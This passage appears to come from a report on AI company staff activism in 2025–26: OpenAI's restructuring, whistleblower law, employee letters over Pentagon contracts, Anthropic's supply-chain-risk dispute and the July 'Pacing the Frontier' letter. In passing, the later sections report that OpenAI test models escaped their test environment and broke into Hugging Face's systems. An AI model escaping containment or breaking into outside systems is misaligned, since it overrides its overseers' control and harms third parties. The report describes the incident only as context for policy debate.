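Under the final arrangement of October 2025, the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can block a model's release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. But OpenAI removed the limits on investors' profits, and the two boards overlap almost entirely. The former employees wanted to preserve the nonprofit's control, and they got a weaker form of it than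 OpenAI had promised when it recruited them.

The attorneys general probably mattered most, since OpenAI could not easily complete the change over their objections. Musk's lawsuit added to the pressure. The former staff could not threaten to stop working, but they could tell officials what the company had promised its staff, evidence an outside critic could not have supplied.

### Laws and courts compared with direct pressure

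Direct pressure worked much faster than new legislation, which would come too late for a researcher worried about a model due for release next week. OpenAI abandoned its exit contracts six days after Vox's first article, while SB 53 took effect nearly 19 months after the right-to-warn letter. By August 2026, Grassley's bill had been pending for 15 months.

A law is harder for a company to undo than a concession to its staff. Google adopted a ban on building weapons after the Maven protest and later deleted it. OpenAI's removal of the non-disparagement clauses was also a company policy. A developer cannot repeal SB 53, although Congress could override it. The law also applies to companies whose staff have never organised, and it protects employees who act alone. These employees gain least from collective pressure because they have no colleagues acting with them.

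In return, staff lose control over which protections they get. Legislators had to satisfy companies, a governor who had already vetoed one bill, and business groups that opposed the next. The resulting law gives staff a right to report certain dangers to certain officials, but it doesn't cover contractors or public warnings. It also doesn't require anyone to act on a report. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a dangerous activity breaks no law, and that no federal agency has clear responsibility for such risks.

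Legal protection can still strengthen direct pressure by reducing the risk to employees who use it. An employee who can safely report a danger to the state has bargaining power inside the company, since managers may prefer to fix a problem before an official asks about it. It is too early to know how often this happens under SB 53. The Attorney General must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers.

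## February to May 2026: staff letters on military use of AI at OpenAI and Google

Whistleblower laws offer little to an employee who objects to a lawful military contract. Many AI company employees were in that position in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use the companies' models for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused, and the government punished it. Employees of OpenAI and Google urged their companies to refuse too. OpenAI signed a contract anyway but strengthened its terms within days. Google signed a contract with weaker terms in April and did not change them.

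### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract with the company that July, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms restricted the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In September the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a court petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that it gave up its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not safe for autonomous warfare and that the law on mass surveillance was out of date.

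Legal experts told Nolan that American authorities can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and feed it to an AI system. Such data can include people's movements, web browsing and finances. An analyst would need a long time to piece together one person's life from these records, but a model could do it for millions of people. Under "any lawful use" terms, which let a government use a model for anything the law permits, the developer would have no grounds to object.

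In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put such terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reports that the government had previously applied this label only to foreign companies, to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

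On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. By September, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

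Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled in its favour on 27 August. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no clear basis to believe the company would sabotage its model (Fortune's *Judge* (2026)). Lin also blocked Trump's ban and an order by Hegseth that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

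But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority shared Hegseth's worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic says it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has installed it on classified systems. That is a good answer to a fear of sabotage during an operation, but the judges' worry does not depend on remote access, since a model can also refuse an instruction because of how its developer trained it.

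On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed panel rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

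### "We Will Not Be Divided"

On the day Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, employees of Google and OpenAI were already signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Without making any threat, they said they hoped the leaders of both companies would "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

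The organisers said they did not belong to any AI company or political group. They checked that each signer was a current employee but let them hide their names from the public, and about half did, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

The letter had just over 200 signers on the evening of Thursday 26 February (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*). The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* soon reported about 225, and Engadget reported more than 450 on Friday. By Saturday there were 666, with 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The total had reached nearly 900 by 10 March.

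By the Saturday, about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 employees at Google's parent company had signed, as had roughly 1% of OpenAI's staff of fewer than 10,000. By contrast, almost everyone at OpenAI had signed the letter that brought back Sam Altman in 2023.

The signers believed that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that its rival would yield. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that this tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand", and they wanted to create "shared understanding and solidarity".

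This is a coordination problem. An executive who expects a rival to sign has good reason to sign too. Refusing would lose the contract and might bring punishment, and the rival's AI could still be used for surveillance. If every developer refused, the Pentagon would have no other developer to turn to and would find it harder to punish them all. The table gives invented payoffs for one company, where higher numbers are better.

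| This company's choice | If the rival refuses | If the rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the terms | 4 | 0 |
| Accept the terms | 3 | 2 |

With these payoffs, each company does best by copying its rival. If q is the probability that the rival will refuse, refusing is better when 4q > 3q + 2(1 − q), which means q must be more than two-thirds. Two companies that would both prefer to refuse may therefore both accept, because neither is confident enough that the other will refuse. In this case the signers were right that information helps, because evidence of opposition inside a rival company can raise q.

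But suppose that being the only company to accept is worth 5 instead of 3, because the sole supplier gets all the business and the government's goodwill. Accepting is then better whatever the rival does, so information about the rival makes no difference. To keep both companies refusing, someone would have to change the payoffs, for instance with a credible threat that staff would leave any company that signed.

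The employees who signed the letter also had limited influence because executives made the decisions, and the Pentagon already had another supplier even if Google and OpenAI both refused. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to do classified work earlier that week.

On Friday 27 February, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, but it reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government punishing Anthropic. OpenAI says it wanted to calm the dispute, and that it asked the government to offer the same terms to every developer and settle with Anthropic. But it had accepted the "all lawful purposes" language that Anthropic had rejected. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", and the two chief executives spent the following days attacking each other.

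### The letter to Jeff Dean and the court brief

More than 100 of Google's AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. They asked for the same limits on Google's Gemini models: no surveillance of American citizens, and no autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reported that Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. As AI specialists, the signers were probably harder to replace than most of the people who signed the open letter, but they did not get enforceable limits.

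On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, 37 Google and OpenAI employees, including Dean, filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting the company. According to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*, they mainly argued that concerns about mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons were justified, that the government had used its power arbitrarily, and that punishing Anthropic would harm the whole industry.

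OpenAI's employees took little risk by signing, because their company also opposed the label, which Altman had called "a very bad decision". Dean was in a more delicate position, since the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google. The brief let staff at rival companies act together without asking their employers to give up any business, which may be why a senior executive could join. Lin later agreed that the government had acted unlawfully, but there is no sign that the brief influenced her. The judges in the Washington case ruled against Anthropic despite receiving fifteen supporting briefs, with 149 former judges among the signatories.

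### What OpenAI agreed to

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI set out three red lines. It would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. It also published part of the contract, which set weaker limits.

The agreement let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". It barred the Pentagon from using them to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy required human control. The surveillance clause ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", in line with existing law, and did not mention data that the government can buy.

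OpenAI relied on technical protections as well. Its models would run only in the cloud, with safety filters that the company controlled, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances would help the government use them. The company argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract does not allow. The cloud-only restriction is an obstacle for a drone that may lose its connection, but it does less to stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets that people or other software then attack.

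The company also said that the contract held the Pentagon to current surveillance and weapons rules, even if the government later relaxed them. The published excerpt specifies a fixed version of only one rule, the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The rest refers generally to "applicable law" and Pentagon policy, which could mean whatever rules are in force at the time.

At least two OpenAI researchers soon publicly criticised the agreement, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, and customers organised boycotts of ChatGPT. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned that layers of secrecy would make it very hard to study how military AI affects civilians. Altman tried to answer thousands of questions on X.

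### The amendment of 2 March

On Monday 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced new terms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman had approached Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to rework the contract. In a message to employees, later posted on X, Altman wrote that the company should not have rushed the announcement. He said OpenAI had been trying to avoid a much worse outcome, "but I think it just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

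The amendment made three changes:

- The Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The earlier text had barred only "unconstrained" monitoring.
- This covers deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal information, such as location records from a data broker.
- The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), may not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

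The rule on purchased data was the clearest improvement, because it restricts something American law otherwise allows. But an agency that collects Americans' data while looking for foreigners can still say that it did not do so intentionally. US foreign intelligence law has a similar limit, yet the NSA has gathered many Americans' communications this way. The main clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could read it as forbidding only what is already illegal. The purchased-data clause records what the Pentagon "understands" the limit to mean, which is weaker than a plain prohibition.

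OpenAI published the two surveillance clauses but no contract text for the exclusion of intelligence agencies. It said only that the Pentagon had "affirmed" the exclusion. The Intercept (2026) argued that the company's muddled statements that week had raised further questions about how far it would go to please the government.

The clause on autonomous weapons did not change. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

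### Which pressure moved OpenAI

Employees, customers and outside critics all objected within the same few days, so their effects are hard to separate. Axios attributed the amendment to a widespread backlash and did not single out any group. Kalinowski's departure probably came too late to affect the amendment, since Nolan reported it on 10 March, eight days after OpenAI announced the new terms.

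Staff did share the criticism that led to the change. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said it had become clear over the weekend that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could make legal surveillance possible. Altman evidently thought he owed employees an explanation, since he sent it to them before posting it publicly. But employees did not threaten to leave en masse, as they had in 2023. Customers could act faster, since anyone can cancel a ChatGPT subscription in a minute and use another company's chatbot.

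OpenAI also lost little by giving way (C in the inequality pL + R > C), because the Pentagon agreed to the amendment so quickly, while the harm to OpenAI's reputation and hiring (R) was growing by the day. The Pentagon had reasons to keep a new supplier, since it had just banned Claude and the war with Iran had begun that Saturday. The wording also let officials maintain that they had conceded nothing. One told Axios that it showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

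Public anger probably forced OpenAI to respond quickly, and dissent among its own researchers made it harder to dismiss the critics as uninformed. Under this combined pressure, OpenAI improved the surveillance clause, but it did not cancel the contract or drop the phrase "all lawful purposes". Either step might have led to the same dispute that Anthropic was having.

### Google's contract

Google's agreement, which became public in late April, lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful purpose" on its classified networks. Nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter after the negotiations became known, and by early May around 1,000 had signed, a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan. Google did not reverse its decision and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so.

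Google's terms restrict the Pentagon less than OpenAI's, as far as the published and reported parts of the two contracts show.

| Subject | OpenAI, as amended in March | Google, April |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | The system "shall not be intentionally used" for it, including with purchased data | The system "should not be used for" mass surveillance |
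| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | The system "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps full control | Google must change them at the government's request |

In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty, while "should not" expresses a wish. Experts told Nolan that Google's wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. He reads Google's terms as requiring the company to remove any safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful. He also cautioned that less was known of OpenAI's contract than of Google's, so unpublished clauses might weaken OpenAI's assurances.

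Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He called it "shameful" that Google could not veto the government's uses and had agreed to change its filters. The anonymous DeepMind researcher accepted that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. He was more worried that once companies had agreed to such terms, they would find it hard to tighten them for later, more capable systems.

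### Why Google did not back down this time

In 2018, Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after about 4,000 employees signed a letter. Current and former employees gave Nolan several explanations for why staff had less influence in 2026.

Layoffs across the industry have made many technology workers more cautious, and the DeepMind researcher added that automation was shrinking workforces further. The low turnout fits this explanation, since the roughly 1,000 signers were 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce, compared with 4.7% for the Maven letter. But the top AI researchers could easily find other jobs, and Anthropic was an obvious employer for anyone who objected to the new terms. Low turnout does not fully explain the outcome either, because OpenAI changed its contract when only about 1% of its staff had signed "We Will Not Be Divided".

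Google had also closed many of the mailing lists and internal forums where earlier protests had spread. The DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues did not know about the letter, and that many had not heard of the contract because management never clearly announced it. A memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships did not explicitly mention the agreement. The secrecy made organising harder, but staff could still use outside websites. In February, "We Will Not Be Divided" had gathered 573 Google signatures in a few days without the old forums. A letter can spread quickly this way when the dispute is already in the news, as Anthropic's was that week.

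OpenAI's openness about its deal may have mattered more than Google's closed forums. Because OpenAI announced the deal and published some of the wording, critics could point to a specific gap and ask the company to fix it. Google's employees and the public learned of its contract from leaks, and the contract received much less public discussion. The researcher suspected that Google hoped people had "moved on" after the anger at OpenAI. He thought staff should use what little leverage they had to ask for more transparency, a smaller demand than cancelling the contract. Google DeepMind's London staff have since turned to a union drive.

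Google could also point out that its competitors OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had already signed agreements with similar terms. The Pentagon had other suppliers in 2018 too, but Google's reputation was at greater risk then because press coverage focused on it, and dropping Maven ended the bad publicity. By late April 2026 Google was one of several suppliers, and users who wanted to leave in protest had fewer alternatives.

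The government's treatment of Anthropic gave Google a stronger reason to resist its staff's demands. Google had lost little by leaving Maven, but a company that refused the Pentagon in 2026 could lose far more than one contract. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business. If Google's managers saw a 10% chance of a similar label costing $5 billion (both figures are invented), that would add $500 million to C, more than twice the value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract. Only a very serious threat from staff could outweigh that expected loss.

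Judge Lin had not yet given her final ruling when Google signed, so its managers could not rely on the courts to protect them. The appeals court's decision in September strengthened the threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

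Google could probably have asked the Pentagon for surveillance clauses like OpenAI's at little risk, so fear of the government does not explain why it accepted less. The Pentagon had agreed to OpenAI's clauses in March without punishing the company, and OpenAI had asked it to offer other developers the same terms. Google's managers may have seen no need for such clauses, having already dropped the company's pledge against weapons and surveillance work in 2025. Most of the staff pressure was also for a larger concession, with the April signers wanting Google to stay out of classified military work altogether. That would have meant refusing the Pentagon just after it had punished Anthropic for refusing much less.

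## July 2026: AI company staff ask for a way to slow development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short letter asking the US government to help build ways to control the speed of AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it alongside his employees. By contrast, the staff who wrote letters about military contracts that spring were arguing with their employers.

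A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In June, Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### What the signers asked for

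The letter begins by saying that AI could greatly improve the future but that nothing guarantees it. The signers write that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would do much of the work of designing and training their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The signers say its effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict, but they see "a real risk" that AI's abilities will grow faster than people can understand or control them.

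In the second paragraph, they write that companies, governments and society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

The signers make their only request in the last sentence, where they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They present this as an extension of the government's existing work on monitoring new models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the Trump administration had already restricted several models that summer, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay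 the full release of another.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. "They don't want a pause," he said. The signers did not describe the tools, propose a speed, or ask anyone to slow down immediately. The OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang coined the word "pacing" before the company dismissed her in October. It can mean anything from a slight delay to a long stop.

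People with very different views could therefore sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Although a signature is good evidence that someone wanted to prepare for a slowdown, it is weak evidence that they wanted one to happen.

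### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signers at launch and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, described it. They included many of the most senior researchers in the industry:

- **Anthropic:** Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann
- **OpenAI:** Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer
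- **Google:** Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety and alignment
- **Meta:** Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research

Two OpenAI co-founders who now work elsewhere, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, also signed the letter. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

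On the evening of the launch, the AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

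The employee counts are rough because LinkedIn, a professional networking site, omits people without a profile and can include former employees who have not updated theirs. Google's percentage is the least reliable because its signer and employee counts seem to cover different groups. The signers included staff from Google Cloud and other parts of the company, but the employee count of 10,219 is a small fraction of the nearly 200,000 people who work for Alphabet. The 199 signers would be 0.1% of Alphabet's whole workforce.

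The order of the three companies is probably right, but it may reflect their managers' attitudes as much as their employees' worries. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter and OpenAI endorsed it, but Google did neither at launch. In February, "We Will Not Be Divided" gathered 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI within days. When the July letter launched, Google had a third as many signers as in February, and OpenAI had more than three times as many.

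Signers also seem to have felt safer in July, since an employee risks little by agreeing in public with the chief executive. About half of those who signed the February letter hid their names, but only 267 of the first 1,134 signers did so in July, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because the two letters dealt with different subjects.

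### Why the demand went to the government

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly although both would gain from cooperating. The table gives invented payoffs for one company, where higher numbers are better.

| This company's choice | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

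Racing earns a company one point more than slowing down, whatever its rival does, so two companies that follow their own interests will both race and get 1 point each. If both slowed down, they would get 3 each. Knowing that the rival's staff are worried does not change the incentive to race.

A penalty can change the result. Suppose inspectors catch a racing company with probability d and impose a penalty of f points. Slowing down is then the better choice when df > 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be more than 2 points, and if they catch one in ten, it must be more than 10. If they cannot detect violations, no penalty is large enough. This helps explain why the signers asked for both technical tools, which would let inspectors verify what companies are doing, and governance tools, which would set the rules and penalties.

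The companies could not easily build such a system themselves. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, pointed out that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust problems, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. American companies also have no power over Chinese ones. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted the economist Christian Catalini, who saw no reason for China to hold back if American laboratories did. That is a strong objection to slowing down in only one country, and the signers had asked for an international effort for the same reason.

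Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, also objected, writing, "It is their company. They could just stop." The prisoner's dilemma is only a partial answer to this, because a company with a lead can slow down a little without losing it. According to Axios, OpenAI had just paused model training after the Hugging Face incident. Companies can also spend more on safety research without anyone's permission. Mowshowitz thought each would benefit from doing so, even if it slightly delayed new capabilities.

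### Pressure on employers or joint lobbying

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the letter was closer to joint lobbying than to pressure on an employer. Sam Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, and that he had already discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, Axios reported. Anthropic had called for a way to pause AI nearly eight weeks before the letter appeared. The signers did not threaten to leave or stop working, and their employers had no demand to refuse and nothing to give up, so the inequality pL + R > C hardly applies.

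Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, so it was not simply a company campaign. Many signers' comments show that they had their own reasons for signing. But an official who knew that OpenAI had worked on the wording might give the signatures less weight as independent testimony from its staff.

The letter put a little more pressure on Meta. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He also told the *New York Times* that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Meta's signers were publicly taking a different view from his. But only 62 of the first 1,134 signers worked at Meta, and they too had addressed their request to the US government.

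Two readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether such a letter could influence the government. One argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as at OpenAI in 2023, and compared this one to physicists' unsuccessful letters against nuclear weapons. The other, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said such statements are very useful because officials know they don't understand the subject well, and a credible signal from experts gives them cover to act. Both comments are anecdotal, but they describe different ways of having influence. AI researchers cannot force a government to negotiate with China, just as physicists could not force one to disarm, but they could make negotiation easier for a politician to support.

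The letter may also give staff some leverage over their employers later. An executive who has publicly said the world may need to slow down will find it harder to dismiss an employee who asks how the company would do it. Schulman hinted at this in his comment on the letter, writing that he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

### Was the wording too cautious?

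Mowshowitz thought the danger was greater than the letter suggests, but he defended its restraint. He argued that its organisers had said about as much as they could without losing important signers. They separated preparation from an immediate slowdown, so people who thought it was too early to act could still sign. They also wrote "pace" instead of "pause" and did not spell out the worst outcomes, so signers did not have to agree on how AI might cause a catastrophe.

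Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, went through the letter clause by clause. He called it progress but thought it understated the danger.

| Wording | Soares's criticism | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A better future "is not guaranteed" | Experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%; people would close a bridge with such odds | Agrees that this sentence understates the danger most |
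| "Emerging risks" | Readers may think of today's security failures when signers mean that AI could replace humanity | The ambiguity is deliberate and helps to gather support |
| Security measures and oversight | Of little use once AI rapidly improves itself | They are necessary, even if they are not enough |
| "Pace" | A way to avoid saying "stop" | A good word, because people can support it without supporting a pause |

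Soares suggested saying that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. He reasoned that "may" already made the sentence cautious enough. Mowshowitz preferred this version but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signers.

He is probably right about the signatures. Sawyer, who doubted that even pacing would do more good than harm, would hardly have signed a letter about stopping. Anthropic and OpenAI might not have endorsed one either. But Soares identified a real drawback. Although some signers thought human survival was at stake, politicians who read only the letter could think the signers wanted a sensible precaution against a distant problem, and could support the letter while doing very little.

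### Who would gain from pacing

Critics suspected that the largest companies wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The Next Web called this "a charge, not a proven motive", and pointed out that it follows every safety letter from a large AI company. In September, the political scientist Dave Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. Karpf agreed that competition made AI more dangerous, but he did not think the industry should regulate itself.

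A limit on the speed of development could help whichever company was ahead when it took effect, because rivals would have less chance to catch up. But the letter concerns automated research at the frontier, so the first limits would apply to the companies whose employees signed it. A rule that applied only above a high level of capability would not affect most smaller developers, while an expensive licence for every model would protect the leading companies. The signers proposed neither, so the charge cannot be settled from the letter alone.

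Other critics feared that the tools would give governments too much power. Mowshowitz, who had little patience for this objection, reported that some opponents called any groundwork for cooperation between countries "international tyranny." Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who signed, had a milder concern. He hoped that the governance tools would not become sprawling or excessive, according to The Decoder. The fear has some basis, because a government that can inspect and delay every large training run can also use that power against companies it dislikes. The Trump administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in 2026 for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

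Mowshowitz's best answer was that governments may intervene anyway. If they have prepared nothing when a crisis comes, he expected they would either be unable to coordinate at all or use much worse methods. This is a good reason to design the tools early, with limits on who can use them and for what, but the letter mentions no such limits.

### What changed by December

In early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher and one of more than a thousand people who had signed the July letter, resigned in alarm at what he had seen in three years at the company. His resignation reached a far larger audience than his signature had, and about 100 million people saw his posts on social media, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

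Days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that went further than the letter. He wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis publicly supported him within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

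The letter clearly influenced how Amodei worded his proposal, since he used its phrase and linked to it. It is much less clear that the letter changed his mind. He had signed it himself, and he gave two other reasons for writing: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. That incident could have prompted both the executives' statements and many of the July signatures, so the letter may not have caused the statements that followed it.

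Coxon's resignation is another possible cause. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that the executives reached their consensus after his warning, though the order of events does not prove a connection. Politics is a third possible cause. The midterm elections were 51 days away when Berkowitz wrote, some legislators wanted the House to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a ban on the most advanced systems. Executives who expected a crackdown had good reason to propose milder rules first. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

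The companies took one step without waiting for legislation. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and OpenAI had announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators' work could make a future slowdown easier to verify, as the July signers had wanted, but it does not itself slow development.

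In Washington, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering making it binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). But Trump wanted development to continue at full speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump backed the construction of more data centres the same day (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*).

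In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a plan for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This was the closest the government came to the international effort the signers had requested. The letter may have played no part, since ordinary diplomacy and the Hugging Face incident could explain the plan. The hotline would help each government learn of the other's accidents, but neither could use it to check whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace of development.

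In November Amodei outlined a proposed federal law that would require risk assessments, tests and audits, and embedded evaluators at every leading developer. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Nearly four months after the letter, such limits were still only a proposal. Amodei was also still far from supporting the ban that Carroll had contemplated in July. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

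## October 2026: OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

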